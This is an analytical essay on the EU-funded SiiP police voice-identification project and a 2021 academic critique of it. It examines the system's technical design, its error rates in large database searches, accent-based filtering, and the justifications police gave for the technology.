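# Jansen, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik on police voice identification: the case of SiiP

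## The 2021 article and the police voice project it examined

The Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SiiP) was a research project that ran from 2014 to 2018 and built software to identify whose voice is on a recording. The European Union paid most of the cost. The partners included Interpol, through which police forces around the world exchange information, and police from Britain, Germany, Italy and Portugal. In *Biometric identity systems in law enforcement and the politics of (voice)recognition*, Jansen, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2021) used SiiP as a case study of the growing use of voices to identify people in police work. Researchers had by then written a great deal about fingerprints and face recognition but much less about voices.

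Jansen, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik published their peer-reviewed article online in the journal *Big Data & Society* on 21 December 2021. Their main claim is that SiiP forms a "regime of recognition", an arrangement that determines how police recognise a voice and what meaning they give it. This regime works through soft biometrics, which are traits such as age, gender, language and accent that describe a person without uniquely identifying them. Its purpose, they write, is "to disembed voice in order to optimise for difference", which roughly means taking a voice out of its original setting and sorting it by what distinguishes it from other voices. They argue that this affects what police do, how far police work reaches, and people's position in society.

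All three authors belonged to DATAJUSTICE, a European Research Council project that ran from 2018 to 2023, according to the project's website. EU research money therefore paid for both SiiP and this study of it. Lina Dencik, of Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Culture, led DATAJUSTICE. Fieke Jansen was finishing a doctorate at Cardiff under Dencik's supervision, and Javier Sánchez-Monedero was at the University of Córdoba in Spain by January 2022.

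"Data justice" is the name of both the grant and an approach to studying data systems. In *Data justice*, Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero (2022) describe the approach as one that puts social justice first by examining which groups bear the burden when institutions sort people by data, and how that sorting builds on older inequalities. They contrast it with work that considers only individual privacy, or that treats unfairness as a bias engineers can remove from the software. This background helps to explain why the questions in the article's abstract concern meaning and power more than error rates.

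### Recognising the speaker

Speaker identification aims to establish who is talking. It needs no transcript and can compare recordings in different languages. Speech recognition turns talk into text, and researchers at the University of York (2026) noted in a policy brief that some police forces already use it. "Voice recognition" can mean either, but in the title of the 2021 article it means recognising the person.

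Fejes, Saraiva and Devenson (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Different Face Masks*, distinguish three forensic methods of comparing voices: trained listeners judge recordings by ear, examiners measure acoustic properties such as pitch and tempo, and automatic systems do all or part of the comparison. An automatic system first converts the sound into numbers that describe the voice's characteristic features. It uses these to build a model of the speaker, commonly called a voiceprint, and then scores how similar two models are.

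The score depends on the recording as well as the person. Fejes and colleagues ran a commercial system on samples from 638 volunteers in eight languages, some recorded through face masks. The error rate for Hungarian speakers rose with a surgical mask and rose further with a thicker FFP2 mask, but it did not change significantly for Georgian, Portuguese and Turkish speakers.

Police can compare voiceprints in two ways, which the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, an adviser to the British government, describes in its *Briefing note on the ethical issues arising from the public sector use* (2025). A one-to-one (1:1) comparison checks a claimed identity. The British tax authority began doing this in 2017, asking callers to repeat the phrase "my voice is my password" and comparing the result with the recording each had made on signing up. A one-to-many (1:N) comparison searches for an unidentified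 voice among the stored voices of N people. The group considers this riskier for privacy and data protection.

The average number of wrong matches also grows in proportion to the number of voiceprints searched. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly matching two different speakers. An impostor who rings the tax office once has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. A search that compares an unknown voice with the voiceprints of 1,000 strangers returns ten wrong names on average, and the right name may not be in the database. Operators can require a closer resemblance before the system reports a match, but they will then miss more of the true ones.

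### What SiiP was for

SiiP's partners wanted 1:N searches because of two problems with tapping phones. They described both in their closing report to the EU, the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's public database of the research it funds.

One was that suspects evade call interception by changing the number, SIM card or account that police are following. They rotate prepaid phones, swap SIM cards, borrow a phone from a passer-by, or use different nicknames on WhatsApp and Skype. Their voice stays the same, so a voiceprint could in principle link the accounts.

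The other problem was the "unknown 2nd side". Police listening to a suspect's phone know who the suspect is but often don't know who is on the other end. The partners estimated, without giving a source, that such conversations make up 30 per cent of all transcripts from lawful interception.

Gideon Hazzani, the project's coordinator, named the same two problems at the first meeting, according to *Fighting crime through innovation in the field of speaker identification* (2014) by Idiap, a Swiss research institute and project partner. The closing report added the aim of filtering out calls by relatives who happen to use a suspect's phone.

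### Money and partners

The EU funded SiiP under grant 607784 of its Seventh Framework Programme, the research programme that preceded Horizon 2020. The individual contributions listed in CORDIS add up to about €10.5 million. The total budget was €15.1 million, according to *SiiP*, the project page of the University of Groningen, which led the legal and ethical work.

Verint Systems Ltd, a security company based in Herzliya, Israel, coordinated the project and received €1.2 million of the EU's money. Interpol received the largest share, almost €2 million, or 19 per cent. The four national police partners were London's Metropolitan Police, Germany's Bundeskriminalamt, the Italian Carabinieri and Portugal's Polícia Judiciária. Together they received about €534,000, roughly 5 per cent, of which the Bundeskriminalamt received under €23,000. These shares are a poor measure of influence, and testing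 software costs less than writing it. Interpol clearly did more than host meetings. It writes in *Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP)* that its job was to make sure the technology met the needs of police in its member countries and respected privacy law and Interpol's own data rules.

The number of partners varies with the date of the source. The project had 17 at its first meeting in June 2014, and later sources usually give 19. CORDIS lists 21, but two of those, the Police Service of Northern Ireland and the Italian company Synthema, left before the end. The original project description mentions police forces in only two countries, Britain and Portugal.

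### From Rome to Lyon

The consortium showed the system to police at three large events. On 1 June 2016, at the Carabinieri's school in Rome, officers from more than 20 agencies watched it pick out and match voices taken from social media, using gender, age, language and accent as identifiers. Interpol's *Speaker identification system undergoes proof of concept test* (2016) records the demonstration as a success. A field test took place in Lisbon on 28 and 29 March 2017. More than 130 people attended, including investigators from about 40 police agencies, according to Interpol's Spanish-language factsheet *Proyecto SIIP (Speaker Identification Integrated Project)* (2017).

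The last field test took place in November 2017 in Lyon, where Interpol has its headquarters. About 110 specialists from more than 50 countries attended. Idiap's *SIIP* (2017) reports that the Metropolitan Police and the Polícia Judiciária used a database of real recordings to show how the system could identify unknown people speaking different languages, from social media or intercepted calls. The partners wrote in their closing report that police had used the Lyon test to solve real cases, but they described none of them.

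All of this comes from the organisations that built the system or had a stake in it, and their announcements of the three events give no error rates. They are good evidence that SiiP existed as working software and interested many police forces, but weak evidence of its accuracy.

The partners' expectations also changed as the project closed. Shortly before the end, they predicted a product within a "very short time" and wanted the EU and Interpol to pay for a spin-off company to sell it, according to CORDIS's *Novel voice recognition technology completes Interpol's legal arsenal*. In the closing report, they still called the system operational and ready to deploy across Europe, but thought uptake of the integrated system "unlikely in the short term" and had turned to separate plans for its parts. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 abstract, in which Jansen, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik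 say SiiP's database was by then the third largest biometric database at Interpol.

### How many police forces already did this

Early in the SiiP project, Interpol sent its member countries a questionnaire about their existing use of speaker identification, and it published the results in April 2016. The most quoted summary comes from the American news site The Intercept, which reported in June 2018 that 91 agencies in 69 countries had taken part and that more than half of them already used automated speaker identification.

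The second half of that summary is wrong, or at least muddled. Fejes and colleagues report that 44 of the 91 agencies (48 per cent) could identify speakers from voice recordings by some method, including analysis by a trained expert, and that 26 of those 44 used automatic systems. Those 26 are 29 per cent of all the agencies, so "more than half" is true only as a share of the 44. Even the lower figures may overstate how common the technology was, since an agency with a voice laboratory had more reason to fill in the form than an agency without one, and Interpol had 190 member countries at the time.

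Newer figures cover forensic examiners, not police forces. For *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons*, Gold and French surveyed 39 laboratories and individual practitioners in 23 countries. Fejes and colleagues read that survey and an earlier one as showing that the share using automatic systems rose from 17 per cent in 2011 to 41.2 per cent in 2019. A rise that large makes it likely that police use has grown too, but it does not show by how much.

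The British evidence is a reason for caution. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group looked for voice recognition in the British public sector and took evidence from the Metropolitan Police, among others. In a note dated April 2025, it reported that it could not identify any current use apart from the tax authority's. The Metropolitan Police had helped to demonstrate SiiP in Lyon more than seven years earlier.

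### The evidence behind the article

Jansen and colleagues used freedom of information requests, interviews and public documents. Freedom of information laws let outsiders ask public bodies for unpublished records, which is useful for studying a project presented to the public largely through press releases and demonstrations. Interviews add the reasons that people involved give for what they did. These sources can help show where SiiP came from and what its makers thought they could learn from a voice, but they cannot establish how accurate the software was.

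This account of the article's argument is based on its abstract and on Jansen's doctoral thesis, a separate work that also describes SiiP. In the thesis, *Data-driven policing* (2022), Jansen examined why European police forces were turning to data systems and how this affected their claim to legitimate authority. The fieldwork centred on Belgium, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the EU institutions in Brussels. It covered two kinds of technology: risk scoring, which estimates who is likely to commit a crime or fall victim to one, and biometric recognition, which identifies people by face or voice. SiiP is one of five biometric cases. The other four concern faces, and include a Dutch system for searching police photographs and a halted trial at Brussels airport.

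Jansen carried out 56 interviews, with 12 experts, 24 police practitioners and 20 "civic actors", mostly people from digital rights, human rights and anti-racism organisations. Most lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. Jansen also observed meetings and read official and technical documents. Access was a problem throughout. British police working on face recognition, then under heavy public criticism, either declined interviews or would not speak on the record, and many practitioners on risk-scoring projects did not reply or said no. The sample therefore leans towards officials who were comfortable explaining their work to an outsider.

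The evidence on SiiP is even narrower. Jansen quotes two practitioners on it, a programme manager and a data protection officer, identified only by their job titles, and otherwise relies on European Commission documents, press coverage and remarks at a 2018 Interpol conference. As insiders, both interviewees are better placed to explain what the police partners wanted from the system and how they justified it to themselves than to judge whether it treated people fairly. Jansen included civic actors for an outside view, but asked them about data-driven policing in general, and most of what they had to react to was better known than SiiP.

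## How SiiP turned a voice into an identity

SiiP passed each recording through a chain of separate programs, each of which added a label or a score. *Towards a breakthrough Speaker Identification approach for Law Enforcement Agencies* (Khelif, Mombrun and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest technical description, covering the system part by part. Engineers at the partner organisations wrote it while testing was still under way. They were describing their own product and left the full evaluation for a later publication. Speaker recognition has since moved largely to neural networks, so their figures are a poor guide to what such software can do now.

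### From recording to voiceprint

For data protection reasons, the developers simulated phone calls instead of collecting live phone taps. Their simulator produced calls as if over landlines, mobile networks, satellite phones and internet calling apps, with invented call records attached. It could generate thousands of different samples by varying the compression and adding noise. For evaluation, the developers also used standard research recordings and material from solved cases that the police partners supplied.

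The other source was social media. A collection tool searched Twitter, Google+, LinkedIn, YouTube and Facebook, and an investigator could narrow the search by language, region or links to a particular person or organisation. The tool extracted the soundtrack from videos, converted it to a standard format and kept the original file as possible evidence. It also saved photographs and details of each post.

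A recording often contains several voices. The investigator could mark the relevant passages by hand or let the software divide the recording by speaker, a step called diarization. The software then reduced each passage to an i-vector, short for "identity vector". This is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, whose length stays the same however long the passage lasts. In the standard formulation,

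s = m + Tw

Here m is a very long list of numbers describing average speech across many people, and s is the corresponding list for this recording. T is a table of numbers, learned from a large collection of speech, that captures the main ways recordings differ from the average. The i-vector, w, records how far this recording differs from the average in each of those ways.

The speaker causes only some of these departures. A poor phone line or a change of language also alters w, so the software next tries to remove everything except the speaker. One technique it uses, linear discriminant analysis, searches for the directions v that maximise

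J(v) = (vᵀBv) / (vᵀWv)

B measures how far apart recordings of different people are, and W measures how much recordings of the same person vary. The software keeps the directions with a high J and discards the rest. After this cleaning, Khelif and colleagues write, i-vectors "are assumed to represent the speaker information in the original recording". To compare two of these i-vectors, the software calculates how much more probable the pair would be if both came from one person than if they came from two.

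Enrolment applies the same process to people the police already know. Officers collect good-quality samples of a suspect's voice, and the system stores the resulting model in the reference database, which the partners call the "blacklist" in their closing report on CORDIS. The model is linked to personal details, social connections and known false identities. A programme manager told Jansen that a search of the database always returned at least three to five candidates.

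### The trait engines

Other programs, which the developers called engines, labelled the same audio by the speaker's traits.

| Engine | What it distinguished | Result reported in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | The speaker's gender | Apparently 98% accuracy |
| Age | Adult or child | 89.8% accuracy |
| Accent | Native, Chinese, Russian, Hindi and Korean accents in English | About 80% accuracy |
| Language | 22 languages | Equal error rate of about 3% on 10-second clips and 0.8% on 30-second clips |
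| Keywords | Words on a list | No figure |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent.

Khelif and colleagues label the 98 per cent figure "SID", their abbreviation for speaker identification. This is almost certainly a slip for "GID", gender identification, because the figure appears in the passage on gender and age and is paired with the result for age. The figure should not be quoted as the rate at which SiiP identified people.

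The published age engine only separated adults from children. Interpol lists age among the things the system could help identify, without mentioning this limit. The developers trained the age and gender engines on about 138 hours of English and German speech. They also ran tests across languages, but a single figure per engine does not show how well either worked on, say, Portuguese.

Random guessing among five equally common accents would be right 20 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent accuracy is well above chance, but one label in five is still wrong. Khelif and colleagues do not report whether the errors fell evenly across the five accents, which matters a lot if police are going to act on the labels.

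The keyword engine differed from the others because it analysed what people said. It transcribed the whole recording and flagged the file if at least one listed word appeared. Another program tried to sort the words by meaning. The order of the engines mattered because transcription is easier once the language is known, so the developers used a software platform called WebLab to run them in sequence. Each engine received the file with the labels attached by earlier engines and added its own.

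### Putting the traits back

The speaker engine is designed to filter out language and accent as noise, while other engines are designed to detect them. The developers wanted both because an accent is also a clue to who someone is. They called the combination "fusion".

In *Inter-Task System Fusion for Speaker Recognition*, Ferras, Madikeri and colleagues (2016) tested two ways of combining the speaker, accent and language systems. One combined their final scores, and the other combined information at an earlier stage, inside the models. Both reduced errors significantly on accented and multilingual recordings from a 2008 American benchmark. Later work on the same benchmark, *A Bayesian Approach To Inter-Task Fusion For Speaker Recognition* (2019), reports relative improvements of up to 10 per cent from adding gender and up to 8 per cent from adding language. A relative improvement of 10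 per cent would reduce an error rate of 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

The gains are useful but modest. The SiiP partners claim more in the closing report, where they call fusion the project's core technology and say, without giving numbers, that it identified far more people correctly than any single engine did.

### What "regime of recognition" might mean

Jansen and colleagues' argument starts from these labels. Their abstract doesn't define "regime of recognition", "disembed" or "optimise for difference", so any step-by-step version of the argument is an interpretation. Jansen's thesis and the engineering of SiiP both help with that interpretation.

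The argument seems to begin with what the software's output means to a police officer. An i-vector means nothing to an officer until the software compares it with another one, but an officer can connect "Adult man, speaks Arabic, Saudi accent" with ideas about who commits which crimes. That example comes from a speaker at Interpol's 2018 conference on SiiP, whom Jansen quotes. The speaker explained that police looking for such a man on social media could use the engines to narrow the search and have a better chance of finding "this fish in the sea".

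Disembedding can be read as the removal of a voice from its setting. A man may tease his cousin on the phone and lecture strangers on YouTube, but both recordings become the same kind of object in a database. The cleaning stage removes the setting almost literally, since it discards whatever in the sound comes from the phone line or the language. The term fits the wider system less well, because SiiP kept call records, details of posts, social connections and transcripts, and so discarded rather little information about the setting. But it had no way to represent the speaker's own understanding of the conversation.

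The phrase "optimise for difference" also literally describes the formula for J above. The software uses that formula to maximise differences between individuals, as any identification system must. The developers built the accent engine on much the same method but trained it to separate accents instead of speakers, so it maximises differences between groups. Jansen and colleagues probably mean group differences, because they tie their phrase to age, language, accent and gender.

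Jansen argues in the thesis that training a system to pick out particular accents, languages and genders exposes people with those traits to more police attention. Borrowing a phrase from the political geographer Louise Amoore, Jansen writes that such a profile can "actively generate recognizability". The same technical process is used to filter out relatives' calls, but police label the relative "innocent", while a stranger who happens to share a terror suspect's accent becomes a "sample" for narrowing the search. Jansen concludes that the police, not the technology, decide how someone is recognised. This may be why the 2021 article uses the word "regime", since the classification depends on police decisions as much as on software.

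### The Saudi accent and the five English ones

In the conference example, the accent engine that Khelif and colleagues describe could not have picked out a Saudi accent in Arabic, because it worked only on English, with native, Chinese, Russian, Hindi and Korean accents. The gender and age engines could still have worked, and so could the language engine if Arabic was one of its 22 languages, which the engineers do not list.

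The partners may have extended the accent engine before the 2018 conference. They had designed the system so that police could plug in engines from other suppliers. On the published evidence, though, the speaker was describing an aim rather than a demonstrated ability.

The choice of accents also fits poorly with the claim about visibility. Speakers of Chinese, Russian, Hindi and Korean do not seem to be the communities that European police watch most closely. The researchers probably chose these accents because they had suitable recordings. So there is little evidence that SiiP as built exposed particular communities. There is better evidence that people promoting it to the police had such uses in mind, and they chose an Arab man as their example.

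### Score or filter

How much this matters depends on what police do with a trait once the software detects it. The engineers mostly wrote about improving a match score. In that design, a mismatch in accent lowers a candidate's score, but a close match in the voice itself can outweigh it. An announcement of the Lyon field test, republished by Idiap, fits this account, since it describes identification through a "fusion" of gender, age, language and accent.

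Jansen's thesis emphasizes filtering, in which police use a trait to decide whether to examine a recording at all. The conference remark supports this, and The Intercept reported that the platform could filter voice samples by the same four traits. Both may come from Interpol's own presentations, so they may not be fully independent. Still, they make it hard to argue that Jansen misread the project.

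The engineers had a technical reason to prefer scores. According to Khelif and colleagues, fusion did better in the 2016 experiments than throwing out candidates whose traits did not fit. But scoring does not remove the concern about groups. If a shared accent raises the score, the remaining false matches will tend to be people who sound like they come from the same place as the suspect.

The thesis and the closing report also disagree about the M:N search, the version of SiiP meant for social media. In the closing report, M is the number of recordings collected online and N is the number of voiceprints in the reference database. The partners give typical figures of about 1,000,000 recordings and 1,000 voiceprints. The software compares every recording with every voiceprint, about a billion comparisons in all, and a few of the recordings may come from people in the database. Even if only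 one comparison in a million produced a false match, police would get about 1,000 false matches.

Jansen describes M:N as a "preselection mechanism". Police start with an unknown offender and use traits to narrow social media recordings to a smaller reference set of voices that fit the profile. N then consists of strangers who share the offender's accent, language and gender, whereas in the closing report it consists of people already enrolled. The system Jansen describes is much more troubling, because a trait alone is enough to bring someone's voice into the next stage of an investigation.

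Jansen cites the closing report, among other documents, for the social media filter, but the report describes no step that selects recordings by accent or age. Its definition of M:N is the safer one to use because the people who built the system wrote it. The two procedures could also be combined, with a filter reducing the number of recordings before matching begins. The conference speaker may have meant this.

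### What an accent filter would do

Suppose police run such a filter on 1,000,000 recordings, each from a different person, and 50,000 of the speakers have the accent they are looking for. Suppose also that the filter is right 80 per cent of the time, both for speakers who have the accent and for those who don't. The 80 per cent is the accent engine's overall figure, which its developers did not measure on a task like this one.

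The filter keeps 40,000 of the 50,000 speakers with the accent and 190,000 of the 950,000 without it. Police now have 230,000 recordings to go through instead of a million, but only about 17 per cent of those speakers have the accent. If the wanted speaker was in the original million, there is a one-in-five chance that the filter removed their recording.

Each added filter leaves fewer candidates but is also more likely to exclude the wanted speaker. At the reported accuracies for gender (98 per cent), age (89.8 per cent) and accent (80 per cent), and assuming independent errors, the wanted speaker would pass all three filters only about 70 per cent of the time.

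The example supports the paper's point that the filter distributes police attention unequally, since someone with the accent is four times as likely to be kept as someone without it. It complicates another point, because a profile that sounds specific would in practice select a large group of people, most of whom do not have the accent.

### Does a voice have a fixed identity?

Other critics have challenged the underlying assumption that a voice carries a stable identity which a machine can extract. In *Biometric imaginaries*, Kang (2022) traces this idea from a 1940s article on voiceprints to modern patents, and finds that the industry depends on treating the voice as a "fixed, extractable, and measurable 'sound object'" inside the body.

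SiiP fits this description only in part. Its engineers knew that one person's recordings vary, which is why the cleaning stage exists. The programme manager whom Jansen interviewed also said that a voice is heavier in the morning, changes with smoking and age, and may sound different at a crime scene. SiiP depended on the weaker assumption that something stable is left once the software has removed the variation. That assumption can be tested, and the speaker-matching error rates are direct evidence about it.

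Kang also argues that developers tend to recast the technical failings of voice identification as a big data problem, which then justifies collecting voices on a massive scale. This finding fits SiiP better. Khelif and colleagues list the small size of existing speaker databases among the problems SiiP had to address, and they planned a central store at Interpol with room for more than a million records.

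In *Sounding out voice biometrics*, Leix Palumbo and Prey (2024) compare how Spotify and Germany's migration office work out identity from the voice. Spotify obtained a patent in 2021 for recommending music by detecting a user's emotions, gender, age and accent from speech, but said that it had not used the invention and had no plans to. The migration office introduced accent analysis in 2017 to check where asylum seekers without accepted papers come from. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two minutes, and the software returns a percentage for each likely language or dialect. The office used it 15,052 times in 2021.

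The German system shows that the Saudi example was plausible. Its reported detection rate for Arabic dialects was around 80 per cent until 2020 and 85 per cent in 2021, about the same as SiiP's developers achieved with English accents. The software came from Nuance, which was also a SiiP partner, although there is no indication that the two systems shared an engine.

Leix Palumbo and Prey see a "logic of mistrust" in both their cases, where the sound of a voice counts for more than what the person says about themselves. But they find that Spotify's patent treats identity as something that shifts with mood and context, while the migration office treats it as fixed. SiiP also treats it as fixed, since a stored voiceprint is useful only if it still matches the person later. It also began from mistrust, because its partners wanted to identify people despite false names and borrowed phones. That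 mistrust is easier to justify toward a criminal suspect than toward someone who has merely arrived without papers, or toward the thousands of strangers whose recordings SiiP would scan to find the suspect.

Leix Palumbo and Prey's main objection to the German system is that an accent does not reveal where someone comes from, because people move, mix with others and pick up new ways of speaking. This applies less to SiiP, because a voice search only has to establish that a man sounds alike in two recordings, not that he is Saudi. But they also point out that people adjust their speech to the listener and the situation, which is a real problem for an accent filter. A man might speak broad dialect on a tapped call to his brother and formal Arabic in a public video, and the filter could then discard the recording the police were looking for.

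## The reasons police gave for identifying people by voice

Legitimation is how an institution makes its use of power appear justified. The sociologist Max Weber argued that a democratic state cannot rule by force alone and needs people to believe in its right to rule. Jansen, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik use this idea as corrected by the political theorist David Beetham, who held that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it by beliefs they share with the people under it. Police who want a new technology therefore have to appeal to what the public already values, such as safety or efficiency.

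Jansen's chapter on biometrics draws on twelve interviews with practitioners, most of whom worked on face recognition in the Netherlands, Belgium or Denmark. They often gave the same reasons as the two SiiP interviewees, but their comments about face recognition are only indirect evidence about SiiP.

### Voice as the next step after fingerprints

SiiP's data protection officer told Jansen that the organisation was already working on biometrics, especially faces, so voice was interesting to develop further. The Dutch police's lead biometrics specialist made a similar point about Catch, the Dutch system for searching police photographs, saying that for a department used to fingerprints, searching faces was "nothing more than a large search engine". When voice is treated as just another biometric, using it seems to need no separate justification.

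Practitioners themselves raised part of the objection. The Dutch specialist pointed out that police have 120 years of experience with fingerprints and that much about faces is "still very uncertain". The SiiP programme manager similarly acknowledged how much one person's voice varies.

Jansen adds that officers lift a fingerprint from a particular place after a crime, but they can take a voice from a phone line or a YouTube video. The SiiP programme manager said that "crime scene means any place or any investigation where police can record a person". This definition greatly extends where police may look for evidence, and the comparison with fingerprints does nothing to justify it.

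### Speed and a billion comparisons

Almost all the practitioners said that machines would save labour. A Danish police privacy officer said that watching camera footage was mind-numbing and required regular breaks. At Interpol's 2018 conference on SiiP, an expert said that a machine makes about 20,000 comparisons in around five seconds, which human experts could neither match nor validate. The expert presented this as an advantage, but it also means that nobody can check most of the comparisons.

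So a lot depends on accuracy. Khelif and colleagues reported equal error rates "as low as 0.5%" for SiiP's speaker engine on older test sets from NIST, the American standards institute that regularly evaluates speaker recognition. That was a strong result, but it was the engine's best and came from benchmark recordings.

The closing report on CORDIS describes a search that compares a million files with 1,000 voiceprints, making a billion comparisons. A false-match rate of 0.5 per cent would produce about 5 million false matches, an average of five per file. If the errors were independent, more than 99 per cent of the files would have at least one false match. The search would take about 69 hours at the speed quoted at the conference, or less with more computers. People would need about 83,000 hours to listen to each false match for one minute.

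The same error rate matters much less in a smaller search. If police compare one unknown caller with 1,000 voiceprints, they get about five wrong names, which an investigator could reasonably check. They would get about 5,000 if they searched the million records planned for Interpol's central store.

A stricter threshold would reduce these numbers, and a rough calculation shows how many true matches it would cost. Assume that the scores of true pairs and of strangers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that police tolerate one false match per million comparisons. Then

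share of true matches missed = Φ(4.75 − 2z)

z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve beyond which one tail holds a share equal to the equal error rate. For a rate of 0.5 per cent, z is 2.58. Φ(x) is the share of the curve below the point x standard deviations above its middle. The result for SiiP's best rate is about 35 per cent, which means police would lose about a third of the true matches. They would still get about 1,000 false ones. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, particularly at the extremes, so this only indicates the scale of the trade-off.

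### What newer systems can do

Speaker recognition has improved a great deal since SiiP. A common test uses VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) gives equal error rates on the original VoxCeleb1 test list of 8.8 per cent for i-vectors and 0.8 per cent for ECAPA-TDNN, a later neural network. SiiP's engine was also built around i-vectors, with some help from neural networks, yet SiiP reported 0.5 per cent on other tests. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which recordings were tested.

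Results are much worse on material closer to what SiiP was meant to handle. NIST's 2024 evaluation included comparisons between phone calls and the sound from videos, sometimes across languages, with speakers of Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports equal error rates between 6.47 and 14.4 per cent for single systems. One model with a rate of 0.76 per cent on VoxCeleb1 had a rate of 8.06 per cent here, even after extra training on telephone speech. Teams usually combine several systems and adjust the scores, which should reduce errors, but probably not to VoxCeleb levels.

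Phone audio adds to the difficulty of identifying people by voice. *Beyond EER* (2026) compares four systems on the same test set. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, their equal error rates ranged from 2.6 to 4.81 per cent. At 8 kHz, the usual rate for telephone speech, two stayed below 8 per cent, while the others rose to 22.14 and 29.7 per cent. A police force could therefore buy a system with low published error rates and find it much less accurate on intercepted calls.

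The table applies the two calculations above to three of these error rates.

| Equal error rate | Source of the rate | False matches in a billion comparisons | True matches missed at one false match per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | SiiP's best benchmark result | 5 million | About 35% |
| 0.8% | ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb1 | 8 million | About 47% |
| 6.47% | Best single system in Barahona and colleagues | 65 million | About 96% |

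Accuracy also depends on who is in the database. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), the rate of correct identification ranged from 76.2 to 91.5 per cent depending on which 75 speakers the researchers enrolled. The paper's method of adjusting scores improved results by three to four percentage points with 75 or 150 people enrolled, and the paper notes that false alarms are hardest to control in large databases. Research on faces suggests one reason. A larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike of the person in the picture, according to the review in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). If the same is true of voices, a larger database produces more false matches, and they are harder for a listener to reject.

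### Whose voices the tests contain

An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups of people. The Dutch biometrics specialist told Jansen that "the whole racial bias story" about face recognition rested on misread studies, and that bias in his supplier's software was almost undetectable in NIST's tests. Even if he is right about faces, his argument doesn't apply to voices, where researchers have done much less to measure bias.

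Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues examined 673 papers presented between 2012 and 2021 at Interspeech, a leading speech research conference, for *A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (2025). Most of the papers reported tests on only one dataset each. In 2020 and 2021, more than half of all evaluations used VoxCeleb1, and many used only its original test set of 40 speakers, who all have names beginning with E and are mostly American men. The 0.8 per cent figure above comes from that test set.

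SiiP's engineers relied on the older NIST tests, which drew mainly on two American collections of phone conversations. The speakers were disproportionately young, and those in the earlier collection were mainly native English speakers, many of them college students. The recordings from solved police cases would have been a better test, but the 2017 paper gives no results for them. Leschanowsky and colleagues looked at only one conference, and they call it speculative to assume that companies have the same habits as researchers.

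The evidence on sex differences is mixed. *Fair-Gate* (2026) explains that a single threshold can produce unequal error rates for men and women because a model may learn to use sex as a shortcut to identity. Removing all information about sex can make the model worse at telling people apart. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports an average gap between the sexes of 0.86 percentage points across 12 models on clean speech, and gaps of 1.22 to 4.93 points in various kinds of noise. Neither sex did worse in every model. The noisy tests were also much smaller, which can inflate a gap by chance. These results are a good reason for police to test their system on their own recordings, but they don't show that voice identification systematically disadvantages either sex.

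More varied training data would help with unequal errors, but Leschanowsky and colleagues warn that collecting it can also do harm, because it means recording more people and making surveillance work better on them. This is close to Jansen's position. Someone who objects to police searching through strangers' voices has no reason to stop objecting when the search becomes more accurate.

### When a voice is the only evidence

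The SiiP interviewees' most persuasive argument was that a voice is sometimes the only lead. The data protection officer recalled YouTube videos in which ISIS members with covered faces executed prisoners, leaving investigators to work from the voice. The programme manager said that police can be "clueless" without fingerprints and cited the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. In the manager's account, voice was the only evidence, and speaker identification led police to a man who sang or rapped on YouTube. The paper reports this story without corroboration, so it shows how people in the project argued for the technology but doesn't document a success.

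CORDIS made a similar case to the public in an article on SiiP. It asked readers to imagine a masked criminal threatening a victim on camera, or a drug suspect on the phone to an unknown person who seems to be in charge. In such cases, it said, "100 % accurate" voice recognition would be a game changer. No system is that accurate, and mistakes are hardest to catch in these cases because police who have only a voice can't check a match until they investigate the person it points to. A voice search also helps only if police already have a recording of the speaker or can find one.

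These examples support comparing the voice in an execution video with those of known suspects. They give much weaker support for scanning a million people's social media posts, or for using the system against ordinary crime. A Belgian police adviser worried about facial recognition being used against ordinary crime, and told Jansen that police would damage public trust if they won it by fighting terrorism and then used the technology in shopping streets.

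SiiP's partners expected a suspect's voice to stay the same when the phone or username changed, but voice cloning has since weakened this argument further. In 2017, Khelif and colleagues listed cloning among the problems facing police, but their paper describes no engine for detecting it. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that three cloning systems often fooled a speaker verification model that wrongly accepted real people only 0.01 per cent of the time. The attackers needed 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech, and many people have posted that much online.

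A cloned voice can lead police to an innocent person. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) describes a test on clones of professional voice actors in which voice identification software attributed 67.5 per cent of one program's clones to the actor whose voice it had copied. Such a match is useful to an actor trying to prove that someone stole their voice, but dangerous for someone whose cloned voice is used in a ransom call. The paper recommends running a separate detector for synthetic speech first. Even so, a voice match now shows that a recording sounds like someone, and police need other evidence that the person spoke.

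### Filtering out innocent callers

SiiP's partners presented filtering relatives' calls on a suspect's phone as a way to protect privacy. The programme manager told Jansen that the platform could "identify the innocent as well".

This argument is better than it may first appear, because the software has to make few comparisons. Suppose that relatives make 200 calls and the software compares each with the suspect's voiceprint. At a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent, police would wrongly keep about one call, and even at 6.5 per cent they would keep 13. Without a filter, they might keep all 200.

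Deciding which calls to discard is difficult. If the software drops every call in which the suspect isn't speaking, it also drops calls by an accomplice who borrows the phone. Police could avoid this by storing the relatives' voiceprints, but then they would be enrolling innocent people to protect them. The partners also wanted an exception for relatives whom a suspect forces to pass messages to other suspects. To apply that exception, the system has to analyse who is at the other end, or what the callers say, before anyone can decide that the call is private. The filter could reduce how much police keep and listen to, but the system would still process relatives' voices. Neither the 2017 paper nor the closing report gives test results for the filter.

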